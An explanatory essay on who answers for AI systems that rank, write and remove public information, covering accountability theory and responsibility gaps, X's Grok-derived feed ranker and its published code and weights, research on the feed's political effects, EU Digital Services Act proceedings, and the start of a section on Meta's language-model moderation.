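# Accountability When AI Systems Decide What People Read and See

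## What accountability requires and how AI systems come to decide what people read

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make many of the choices about public information that editors, moderators and volunteer encyclopedists used to make. They order and remove posts in social media feeds, rewrite headlines and edit reference works, and some publish news articles, often with little or no human input into each decision. A recommender system selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do with them. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read, classify and write text. An AI agent is a language model that plans several steps, such as searching, emailing and publishing, and carries them out with tools. A system's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and could switch it off. Accountability concerns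 who must answer for what these systems select, write and remove, to whom, and what happens if the answer is inadequate.

Suppose the night editor of a regional newspaper leads tomorrow's front page with a council plan to close a bus depot instead of the arrest of a well-known footballer. Anyone who dislikes the choice knows where to complain. A colleague can ask her about it at the morning meeting, and she can explain that thousands of people ride those buses and that television will cover the arrest heavily anyway. The editor-in-chief can swap the stories in the next edition. If the night editor keeps choosing badly, she may lose her job.

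Now the newspaper lets a recommender system fill the top of its website. The software estimates how likely each visitor is to open each story and puts the likeliest at the top. Most visitors get the story about the footballer and some get the one about the bus depot, but nobody at the paper chose which story each visitor would see. An engineer can explain what quantity the system predicts, but probably can't say why a particular visitor got a particular story at a given moment. There is no longer a single front page to argue about, since two neighbours may see different ones, and a bus passenger who never saw the depot story doesn't know there was anything to complain about. The night editor still works there, but it has become hard to say what she should answer for.

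### Accountability as a relation between people

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, professional body, superior or journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability" as praise for organisations that behave openly and well, and an outsider can check whether it is met.

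For Bovens, giving an account differs from merely providing information because whoever gives it may face consequences, even if none are ever imposed. Consequences include a fine, having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the decision. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, for example, can usually only expose a failure and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

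Transparency alone does not meet this standard. A platform could publish every line of its ranking code and still be unaccountable in Bovens's sense if no one in particular had the standing to question it and its answers could have no consequences for it. Control does not meet it either, since an owner can order an engineer to change a feed without anyone explaining the change.

Five questions follow from the definition, and one can ask them of any automated decision about what people read.

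1. Who decided? There has to be an actor, and with software the candidates include the person who pressed the button, the company that runs the system and the supplier that built it.
2. Who can find out why? A forum that cannot get at the reasons cannot ask a sensible question, so access to records, and to people who understand them, comes before judgement.
3. Who must explain? This asks for an obligation. A company that explains itself only when it feels like it has none.
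4. Who can reverse the decision? Bovens counts blocking or amending a decision among the consequences, and for someone whose article has vanished it is often the one that matters.
5. Who bears the consequences? Bovens means consequences for the actor. But the reader who got a false story bears some too, and so does the person the story was about, and it is worth comparing those who pay with those who had control.

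Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind. Public officials owe an account because they hold public office, but most operators of feeds and news sites are companies. A company may owe an explanation under a statute, a contract or a professional code, or it may offer one because silence looks bad. Sometimes it owes no one an explanation. Whether an operator must explain its decisions therefore has to be established case by case, and is a separate question from whether it should.

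### Editorial and distributional decisions

The night editor made two decisions. She decided that the depot story was fit to run under its headline, which is an editorial decision, a choice about what to write, select, headline, correct or remove. She also made a distributional decision, a choice about whom to show an item, how prominently and in what order. A print editor makes both decisions together because every reader gets the same front page. Online, the newspaper still writes the story and the headline, but another company's recommender system may determine how many people see them.

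An editorial decision usually leaves visible evidence. A writer can see that an editor cut her third paragraph. A decision about distribution can leave her article unchanged but show it to a tenth as many people, and she may well assume that readers weren't interested. Distribution decisions are also harder to correct. A newspaper can correct a false sentence for every later reader, but nobody can change what a feed showed people last Tuesday. And since a ranking is seldom true or false, someone who complains about one has to argue that it was unfair or harmful, which is harder to show than an error of fact.

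Petter Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* for separating the two judgements in scientific journals where AI agents write and review the papers. Such a journal would first decide whether the evidence supports a claim, then use a separate ranking to decide how much attention the claim deserves. Traditional journals combined these judgements partly because they had limited space, as did printed newspapers. Separating them helps establish who must answer for each, but the separation is incomplete, because a platform that ranks a post so low that nobody sees it has in effect removed it.

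### How much a person still does

Automation comes in degrees. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) recommends a ten-level scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Four levels are enough for editorial work.

| Step | What happens on the front page | What a person can later explain |
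|---|---|---|
| The tool suggests | Software proposes stories; the editor picks one of them, or something else | Why she picked that story |
| A person approves (human approval) | Software picks; nothing appears until the editor accepts it | Why she let that story through |
| A person monitors (human monitoring) | Software publishes at once; the editor watches, samples or corrects afterwards | Why she did or did not step in, if she saw it |
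| Nobody looks at single decisions | Software publishes; people see only totals, such as clicks | Why the system has the settings it has |

With each step down the table, the explanation a person can honestly give has less to do with the story itself. Each step also includes a range of practices. Human approval, for example, can come from an editor who has a whole afternoon for one article or from one who gets through 200 in an eight-hour shift, at under two and a half minutes each. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, weakens the check further.

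A newsroom can move down the table without anyone deciding that it should. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed 209 works, mostly on journalism, human-computer interaction and algorithmic fairness, and concluded that editorial authority is moving in two directions. They define editorial authority as the combination of the right to decide what gets published, recognition as a source of knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome.

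In the newsroom, authority moves from journalists to language models through habit rather than policy. Text in house style has normally been checked by an editor, so journalists tend to trust generated text in that style as if it had been checked too. Rejecting or thoroughly reworking a generated draft often takes more effort than writing from scratch, so the model's first framing survives. The journalist becomes a validator rather than an author, still accountable for the published article but with less control over how it was produced.

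Authority also moves from news organisations to platforms and vendors. Publishers already depended on platforms for readers and revenue. Now they depend on some of the same companies for the tools they write with, which makes those companies hard to challenge. Sorrentino and colleagues describe small newsrooms as the worst placed because they lack the money and staff to resist or negotiate. Platforms also depend on publishers to some extent, because they use publishers' content and gain legitimacy from it.

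This is the three reviewers' interpretation of a literature, and they acknowledge that another team might have organised the material differently. They do not measure how much authority has moved, or in how many newsrooms, and they call for studies that would. The pattern is still definite enough to look for in single cases. The power to decide and the ability to find out why a decision was made shift towards the supplier of the model or the feed, while the journalist still has to explain the decision.

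### Blame that lands nowhere, and blame that lands on the wrong person

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that, with learning machines, control had already drifted so far that nobody had it. His argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, control passes from the manufacturer, who specifies what the machine will do, to the operator, who switches it on and accepts responsibility for as long as it behaves as specified. If it explodes instead, the manufacturer is responsible.

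A machine that learns while it runs disrupts this arrangement, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which leads to a large financial loss. The algorithm was sound, and the operator did nothing wrong. This is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed.

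Matthias does not think a supervisor would close the gap either. People cannot supervise a machine that is too fast for them or has better information than they do. Cost is also an obstacle. Matthias remarks that if a human expert could stand behind every machine, nobody would need the machine. This fits news feeds fairly well, since a company buys ranking software because it cannot pay people to do the ranking.

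Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and corporations can produce responsibility gaps without any learning software, and they divide the problem into four. On their reading, Matthias dealt with the gap in culpability, or who deserves blame. The other three are gaps in moral accountability, when people who use an opaque system can no longer explain their own conduct to one another; in public accountability, when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency; and in active responsibility, when designers do not see preventing harm as part of their job. The division matters for Bovens's questions because a person may be blameless and still owe an explanation. An argument that nobody deserves blame for a bad ranking therefore does not show that nobody has to account for it.

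The problem of many hands is older than AI ranking systems. Dennis Thompson (1980) described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*: when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it becomes difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Ranking systems have the same problem. Different people choose the quantity to predict, collect the data, train the model, set the thresholds, sell the product and install it, and several of them have changed jobs by the time something goes wrong.

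Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top and pass blame down the chain of command, hold any member liable for the whole, or work out what each individual contributed. Courts and regulators often choose the first, which spares them from working out who did what. Holding any member liable for the whole is quick but usually unjust. Thompson argues for holding individuals responsible, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects the main excuse against doing so, "someone else would have done it". If that excuse were valid for one engineer, it would be valid for everyone who could have replaced her, and no one would be responsible for something that people plainly did.

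In other cases, people quickly blame the wrong person. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent much of their flying time monitoring automatic systems suddenly had to fly manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. When they did lower it, the angle returned to the range that the computer accepted as valid, and the stall warning resumed. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical report mentioned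 only further down that Airbus knew of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part, though not yet on this aircraft.

An editor who approves a machine-written article containing an invented quotation might end up in a similar position, depending on what she had to work with. Elish offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample in which the nearest human did not take the blame. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not detect the fault except through patients' reports of pain, months of inquiry came before the publicity, and the manufacturer was blamed. An editor who had the time to check, something to check against and the authority to refuse, but didn't check, isn't a crumple zone. If she lacked any of these, the label would start to fit. Elish also grants that automation has made flying much safer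 overall, so the unfairness is not an argument against automation itself.

### The reply that there is no gap

A number of philosophers think that Matthias saw a gap where there is none. Their simplest reply is that a company chose to switch on a ranking system because it expected a benefit, even though it could not predict the system's individual outputs. Matthias himself describes the ordinary rule that an operator accepts responsibility for a machine by switching it on, and "I could not have predicted that" sounds weak from someone who chose an unpredictable machine. He partly addresses this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warning, but he sets this aside as a separate point, when it may be the main one for news feeds.

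Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies the gap on more general grounds, which *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out as a dilemma. If responsibility for a machine's harm traces back to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it doesn't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so the demand for one is misplaced and there is still no gap. The logic is hard to fault, but in the second case it is little help to a publisher that lost its readers overnight and still has nobody to blame.

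*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that incomplete knowledge or control is not enough to abolish responsibility, because people act under both conditions all the time and still hold one another responsible. But it finds that Tigard gives no reason to continue this practice. It suggests that holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible, which would be a reason to keep asking operators for answers even where the first answers are poor.

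Maximilian Kiener (2024) goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, finding an abundance of responsibility where Matthias found a shortage. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should punish the driver, but he would behave appallingly if he shrugged it off as bad luck, and the parents may demand that he tell them what happened and what care he took. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, whether or not they were at fault. If software were driving the lorry, engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers may all owe the parents an answer.

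Kiener's account suits editorial decisions better than the language of blame does, because a misled reader or a demoted publisher mostly wants an explanation and a correction. But it requires somebody who caused the harm, and with a feed the harm may be that some people did not see something. It is unclear what counts as causing that. The account also makes many people answerable, which brings back the problem of many hands, since twenty people who each owe part of an answer may well give a less complete one than a single night editor would.

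### Answering for one decision and answering for a policy

Part of this dispute arises because people don't specify which outcome someone must answer for. Thompson insists on describing outcomes narrowly. No individual seems to have caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill", but it is possible to name people responsible for "the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling the well". A pattern of decisions can also count as an outcome. "The feed damaged local news" doesn't describe anyone's act, so a narrower description is needed, such as "the product team began ranking by predicted comments and never tested what this did to local news".

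If a system removes or demotes posts ten million times a day and gets one in ten thousand wrong, it makes a thousand mistakes a day. Nobody chose any particular mistake, but somebody set the threshold, or left it where it was, knowing roughly how many mistakes it would cause. Matthias argues that such figures don't help decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance doesn't guarantee against an error. He is right about a single error, but the error rate is exactly what we should ask for when judging the policy, and Thompson's rule on ignorance applies to it directly. Under that rule, an executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

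Different people also set the policy now. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems in public agencies shifted discretion from case workers, who met the citizens they decided about, to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public seldom sees and who often work for private contractors. Discretion over what people read shifted away from the night editor in much the same way.

There is no settled view of what would count as a good answer at that level. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges, which can collapse without anyone deserving blame if everyone took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that what counts as reasonable care is exactly what is in dispute for AI. The problem is worse for feeds because there is less agreement about what counts as a failure than there is for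 bridges.

A writer whose article the system wrongly removed needs a person who can review the article and restore it. Knowing the system's error rate doesn't help her. But even a thousand successful appeals a day would not change the threshold for removal. Törnberg proposes measures that would help with both problems: identifiable human or organisational operators behind the agents, records of what the agents did, written reasons for editorial decisions, and appeals to someone independent. To oversee the policy, Thompson would name people in advance to watch the design of the organisation and recommend changes to it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. These overseers need to be independent and to know the system well, and Thompson admits that the two requirements conflict. The people who know a ranking system best are usually the ones who built it, and its owner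 pays them.

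## X's feed, ranked by a model derived from Grok

X, formerly Twitter, opens on a "For You" feed that mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't. A recommender system picks and orders all the posts, and nobody at X reviews the result before the user sees it. X has published more of its ranking code than any other large platform, so its feed is a good test of how much publishing code helps people learn why a post did or did not appear.

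On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to release within seven days all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends. He also promised to repeat the release every month with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code appeared that month on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The next update listed in X's documentation came in May, and a much larger one followed in August.

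### How X assembles the feed

In the documentation published with the code, X (2026) describes a fixed sequence of steps.

1. The system fetches the user's recent history (what she liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts she follows.
2. It gathers candidates from two places. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from the accounts she follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches posts from everyone else. Phoenix converts the user and each post into a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers.
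3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, her own posts, and anything from accounts or with keywords she has muted.
4. For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates the probability that she will take each of a set of actions. The documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting and watching a video. Four count against the post: marking it "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.
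5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that fixes how much that action counts, and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts those from accounts she doesn't follow.
6. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

In the August version of the code, the sorting stage cuts a few thousand candidates to 50, and 35 reach the screen. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one programmer's AI-assisted reading of the repository, explains the extra 15 as spares, because the last check will remove some posts and X doesn't want gaps in the feed.

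Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. X adapted its design from Grok-1, an openly released version of Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. Phoenix is trained on what users did with earlier posts and predicts what each user will do with new ones. The Grok chatbot itself does not evaluate the posts, so it is slightly misleading to say that "Grok ranks the feed".

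X also built Phoenix to score each post against the user alone, so that one candidate cannot affect another's score. This keeps scores consistent and lets the system reuse them. Phoenix therefore doesn't compare posts the way the night editor compared the bus depot story with the footballer story. Other software sorts the scores to order the feed. Explaining why the depot post lost to the footballer post requires explaining two separate predictions and the weights.

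### What was easier to see in 2023

Twitter first published parts of its ranking code in March 2023. In CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Sol Messing called that release highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were not authentic. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the system then used hundreds of hand-designed features, which are pieces of information about a post, its author or the viewer, such as whether the author has a verified account. Because engineers chose the features, outsiders could at least read what the engineers had thought worth measuring.

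The 2023 release also included weights for different kinds of engagement. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites figures from Messing showing that a reply carried 27 times the weight of a like, and a reply that drew the author back into the conversation carried 150 times the weight of a like. X left such numbers out of the January 2026 release "for security reasons", it said, as reported in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X wrote in its documentation that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving the transformer to predict what was relevant to each user from their history.

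The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, including the probability that a user would give negative feedback. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, therefore overstated the change when he told Engadget that the old system counted real likes and shares while the new one predicts them. The new system differs in how it makes those predictions. A reader of the old code could find many of the inputs and ask why, for example, verification was one of them. The new code shows a user's past actions going in and probabilities coming out, but the connection between them lies in values the network learned in training.

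### Two posts and two sets of weights

An example with invented numbers shows what an outsider can and cannot work out from this formula. In it, a user might see a post about the council's plan to close the bus depot and a post about the footballer's arrest, and the model predicts only three actions.

| | Depot post | Footballer post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a reply | 1% | 4% |
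| Probability of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Score if like = 1, reply = 2, "not interested" = −10 | 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.01 = **0.11** | 0.04 + 0.08 − 0.04 = **0.08** |
| Score if like = 1, reply = 10, "not interested" = −10 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = **0.19** | 0.04 + 0.40 − 0.04 = **0.40** |

The depot post ranks first under the first set of weights, but the footballer post ranks first by a wide margin under the second. The user, the posts and the ranking formula are the same in both cases. The only difference is that someone decided a reply should count for more. A person with the code but not the weights could confirm that X adds up weighted predictions, but could not tell which post the user would see first.

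The weights alone would not explain the order either. Suppose X published the second set, but its model had learned from different data and put the chance of a reply to the footballer post at 1 per cent instead of 4. That post's score would fall to 0.10, and the depot post would rank first again. To explain the order, an outsider needs the trained model, which produces the probabilities, and the user's history, which the model takes as input. To explain why the model predicts 4 per cent and not 1, she also needs to know what it was trained on. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he would want to see the training data, among other things, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do.

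### The Leibniz Institute's objection and Musk's defence

In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, which came out within days of the release, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) in Hamburg calls the new code less transparent than it looks. Earlier versions, he says, directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican over Democratic posts. Any such preference would now be inside the trained model, where nobody can read it. Wiedemann reasons that populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions through insults, emotional content and disinformation, so a model that learns what gets reactions will learn to promote those accounts without Musk having to tell his programmers to favour them.

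The first half of this claim follows from the design and is hard to dispute, since a slant in the model would not be visible in any line of code. The second half, that the model does favour the right and for this reason, is an inference, because Wiedemann, like other outsiders, could not examine the trained model. It has some support from an earlier study, which found that Twitter's feed algorithm already prioritised right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, before Musk took over. A newer study fits the claim less well. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's algorithm put engagement above everything else and showed more ragebait, posts meant to provoke anger, to people who identified as Democrats. The reason for that difference is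 unclear, and angering Democrats to keep them posting may have a quite different effect from persuading them.

Wiedemann's argument also changes where the decision is made but doesn't eliminate it. People at X chose to rank posts by predicted reactions, and that choice is described on the first page of the documentation. They can answer for it even if nobody can answer for any individual prediction.

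When the code came out, Musk conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" and needed massive improvements, but said that people could at least watch X struggle to improve it. He added, "No other social media companies do this." Engadget agreed that X was the only major network to open-source elements of its recommendation algorithm. The comparison is sound, and readers who dislike their feeds on other large platforms have less to go on. But it doesn't answer the objection that the release looks like an opportunity for oversight without being one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that such releases "give you a pretense" of transparency but can't be used for real auditing. Lazzaroni said he had the code for running the algorithm but lacked the model it needs.

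### What the releases of May and August added

X's update of 15 May 2026 partly answered Lazzaroni. It included a small trained version of Phoenix, in an archive of about three gigabytes, and a single program that uses it to retrieve and rank posts, so outsiders could now run the process from end to end. But this version had only two transformer layers, so its predictions may not match those behind anyone's actual feed. The update still left out the weights, but it added the code that fits advertisements into the feed and a service called Grox, which classifies posts by topic, detects spam and helps to enforce X's rules.

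They came on 13 August. The release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the main values.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
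| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Users divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would never affect a score. Although X had published the exact weights, people confidently misread them until someone who knew the system explained them.

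With the August weights, the depot post in the invented example scores 0.057 and the footballer post 0.047. If the model put the chance of "not interested" for the footballer post at 0.3 per cent instead of 0.4, that post would score 0.090 and rank above the depot post. Even when outsiders know the real weights, a change of 0.1 percentage points in a prediction they cannot check can reverse the order of the two posts.

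The August code also shows many adjustments that people at X set by hand and the system applies after the model makes its predictions. JOPR describes several of them. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth place. If two users follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. These are in effect editorial policies. Someone at X thinks that strangers should count for less than friends, that newcomers deserve a chance and that conversation between acquaintances is worth encouraging. Those judgments are open to argument in a way that the inside of Phoenix isn't. The repository even contains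 a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant statute quoted above the code, which comes close to giving a written reason for the rule.

A separate set of rules determines whether the feed may show a post at all, and these rules are stricter when the reader doesn't follow the account that posted it. If a spam detector flags a post, the system can stop recommending it while followers still see it as usual, so the person who posted it notices only that new readers have stopped coming. X started a pilot called "Under the Hood", which lets users download a file listing the labels that the system applied to their account or posts over the past month. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the pilot began with a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted ten times or more in the previous month.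 The pilot is an improvement for these users because they can find out that a label exists. However, the file contains only totals, and a post without any label can still rank low because Phoenix predicted that few people would react to it.

Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could now run the ranker themselves. They can run it on synthetic data, which Antipov says the release includes along with the code X uses to train and serve Phoenix. According to the anonymous notes *What's missing* (2026), X has not released the trained model behind the live feed, the instructions given to Grox, or the auction that selects advertisements. X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post will break its rules, because spammers could use them to evade those rules. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the systems to everyone, but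 a much weaker one for withholding them from a regulator or a researcher bound to confidentiality.

Bekavac and Mayer of the University of St. Gallen studied how such gaps affect an audit. They examined the 2025 update of X's older repository, which had about 615,000 lines and already used Grok in moderation, annotation and ranking. Starting from the finished timeline, they traced each decision back through the code until they reached either its source or a dead end, meaning a model, service, list or setting that the code relies on but the release omits. They found 13 dead ends. The parts that determine which posts the system filters and how it ranks them were among the hardest to inspect, and harder still where Grok was involved. They also found 36 references to settings in leftover code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer used, which could be mistaken for further gaps. Their method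 still applies to the 2026 repository, but their count does not, because that repository has a different design and now includes the weights. Outsiders also still cannot confirm that the code they are reading is the code that runs, a problem Bekavac and Mayer take from earlier research.

On 15 July Musk announced that X would open its entire codebase without exception once a security review was complete, and would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release did not yet fulfil that promise, because its Grok systems remained private. Published settings also go out of date. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on 20 October that Musk had announced two changes to the ranking, which would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, so the August weights would no longer describe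 it accurately.

### What such a feed can do to opinion

The best evidence that the order of posts can affect people comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published in *Nature*. In the summer of 2023, the survey company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each user to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, since any user could switch between the two feeds.

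Before the study, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Because participants were randomly assigned to a feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among those who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the rest.

Switching it on changed several things. The table compares the two groups of people who began on the chronological feed.

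| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

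The switch moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The shift is small, but seven weeks is a short time and X has many users. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with, or on how much they disliked the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political attitudes. This was tested on the larger of the two groups, 3,759 people against 1,206, so the sample was probably not too small to detect one. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news media, and that people exposed to it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed, so they kept seeing the posts.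 This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect, since it only tested switching the algorithm off.

The study has several limitations. The effect appeared among people who had switched away from the default feed before the study began, and they may differ from the average user. Participants reported their own attitudes, and about 85 per cent said they had kept to the assigned feed most or all of the time. The main limitation is that the data come from the summer of 2023, about two and a half years before X released the code of the Phoenix ranker and a year before Musk endorsed Trump. The data establish that a feed of this type can shift political opinion, but not whether the current feed does so, in which direction or how strongly. Researchers could repeat the experiment, since users can still choose the chronological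 feed.

In another independent experiment, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, which suggests that the order of posts itself can affect users' attitudes.

A user who distrusts X's ranking can leave it with one tap, and EU law requires X to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling her. But if the 2023 results still hold, leaving won't undo what the ranking has already done, which complicates accountability. Part of the effect remains in the list of accounts she follows, which looks to her like her own choice.

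### The European Commission's case

X publishes its code voluntarily, but the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, can require X to explain how its recommender systems work. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023.

Two years later, in December 2025, the Commission issued its first decision and fined X 120 million euros, the first fine for a very large platform under the DSA. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the three breaches. X sold the blue checkmark, which had once confirmed identity, in a way that deceived users; did not make its archive of advertisements properly accessible; and restricted researchers' access to public data. The ranking of posts was not one of the breaches. The Commission mentioned it only in passing, when it noted that paying subscribers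 got more visibility for their replies.

The decision did make clear who had to account for X's conduct. The Commission addressed it to X's Irish company, the two holding companies above it and Musk personally, on the ground that he controls all three companies and forms one economic unit with them. It treated the organisation as a single actor, a method Bovens would recognise, but it also named the man at the top. The Commission did not publish the decision, however, and the public could read its reasoning only because a Republican-controlled committee of the US House of Representatives released the text at the end of January 2026.

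On 26 January the Commission extended its 2023 proceedings on how X manages the risks of its recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension covers X's move to a recommender system based on Grok (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*). On the same day the Commission opened a separate investigation of the Grok chatbot, after X users had used it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. In such cases the Commission can request information, carry out inspections and impose interim measures, so it could, in principle, obtain the trained model and the training records that outside researchers lack.

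In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to reverse its DSA violations (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). No decision on the recommender system had become public by early December 2026, more than ten months after the extension and almost three years after the original proceedings began. The investigation of the chatbot was also still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) called it a test of whether the law can be enforced. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X had built it into the service. She argues that sexual images of children are indisputably illegal, and that if the Commission cannot secure consequences there, it will struggle with harms that people disagree about. One such harm is a political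 slant that nobody programmed, in a model that outsiders cannot inspect.

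## Meta's replacement of human moderators with language models

Meta increasingly uses language models to decide whether posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns. It used to leave many of these decisions to people at outside firms, but in 2026 it began handing them to language models on a large scale. Users can notice and appeal a removal, unlike a low ranking by X's model, which reduces how many people see a post.

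### The path of a post before and after March 2026

Suppose a passenger organises a protest against the closure of a bus depot and posts the time and place in forty Facebook groups within an hour. Her posts would look a lot like spam to software.

Under the older arrangement, Meta's software scanned posts for violations, and users reported others. The software handled some cases alone. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes how moderators at companies such as Accenture read and decided others. If Meta removed the passenger's post, she could appeal, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company restores posts it removed by mistake. If the appeal failed, she could turn to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its decisions. In the EU, she could also go to an independent dispute body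 such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), which takes disputes about removals from the previous six months.

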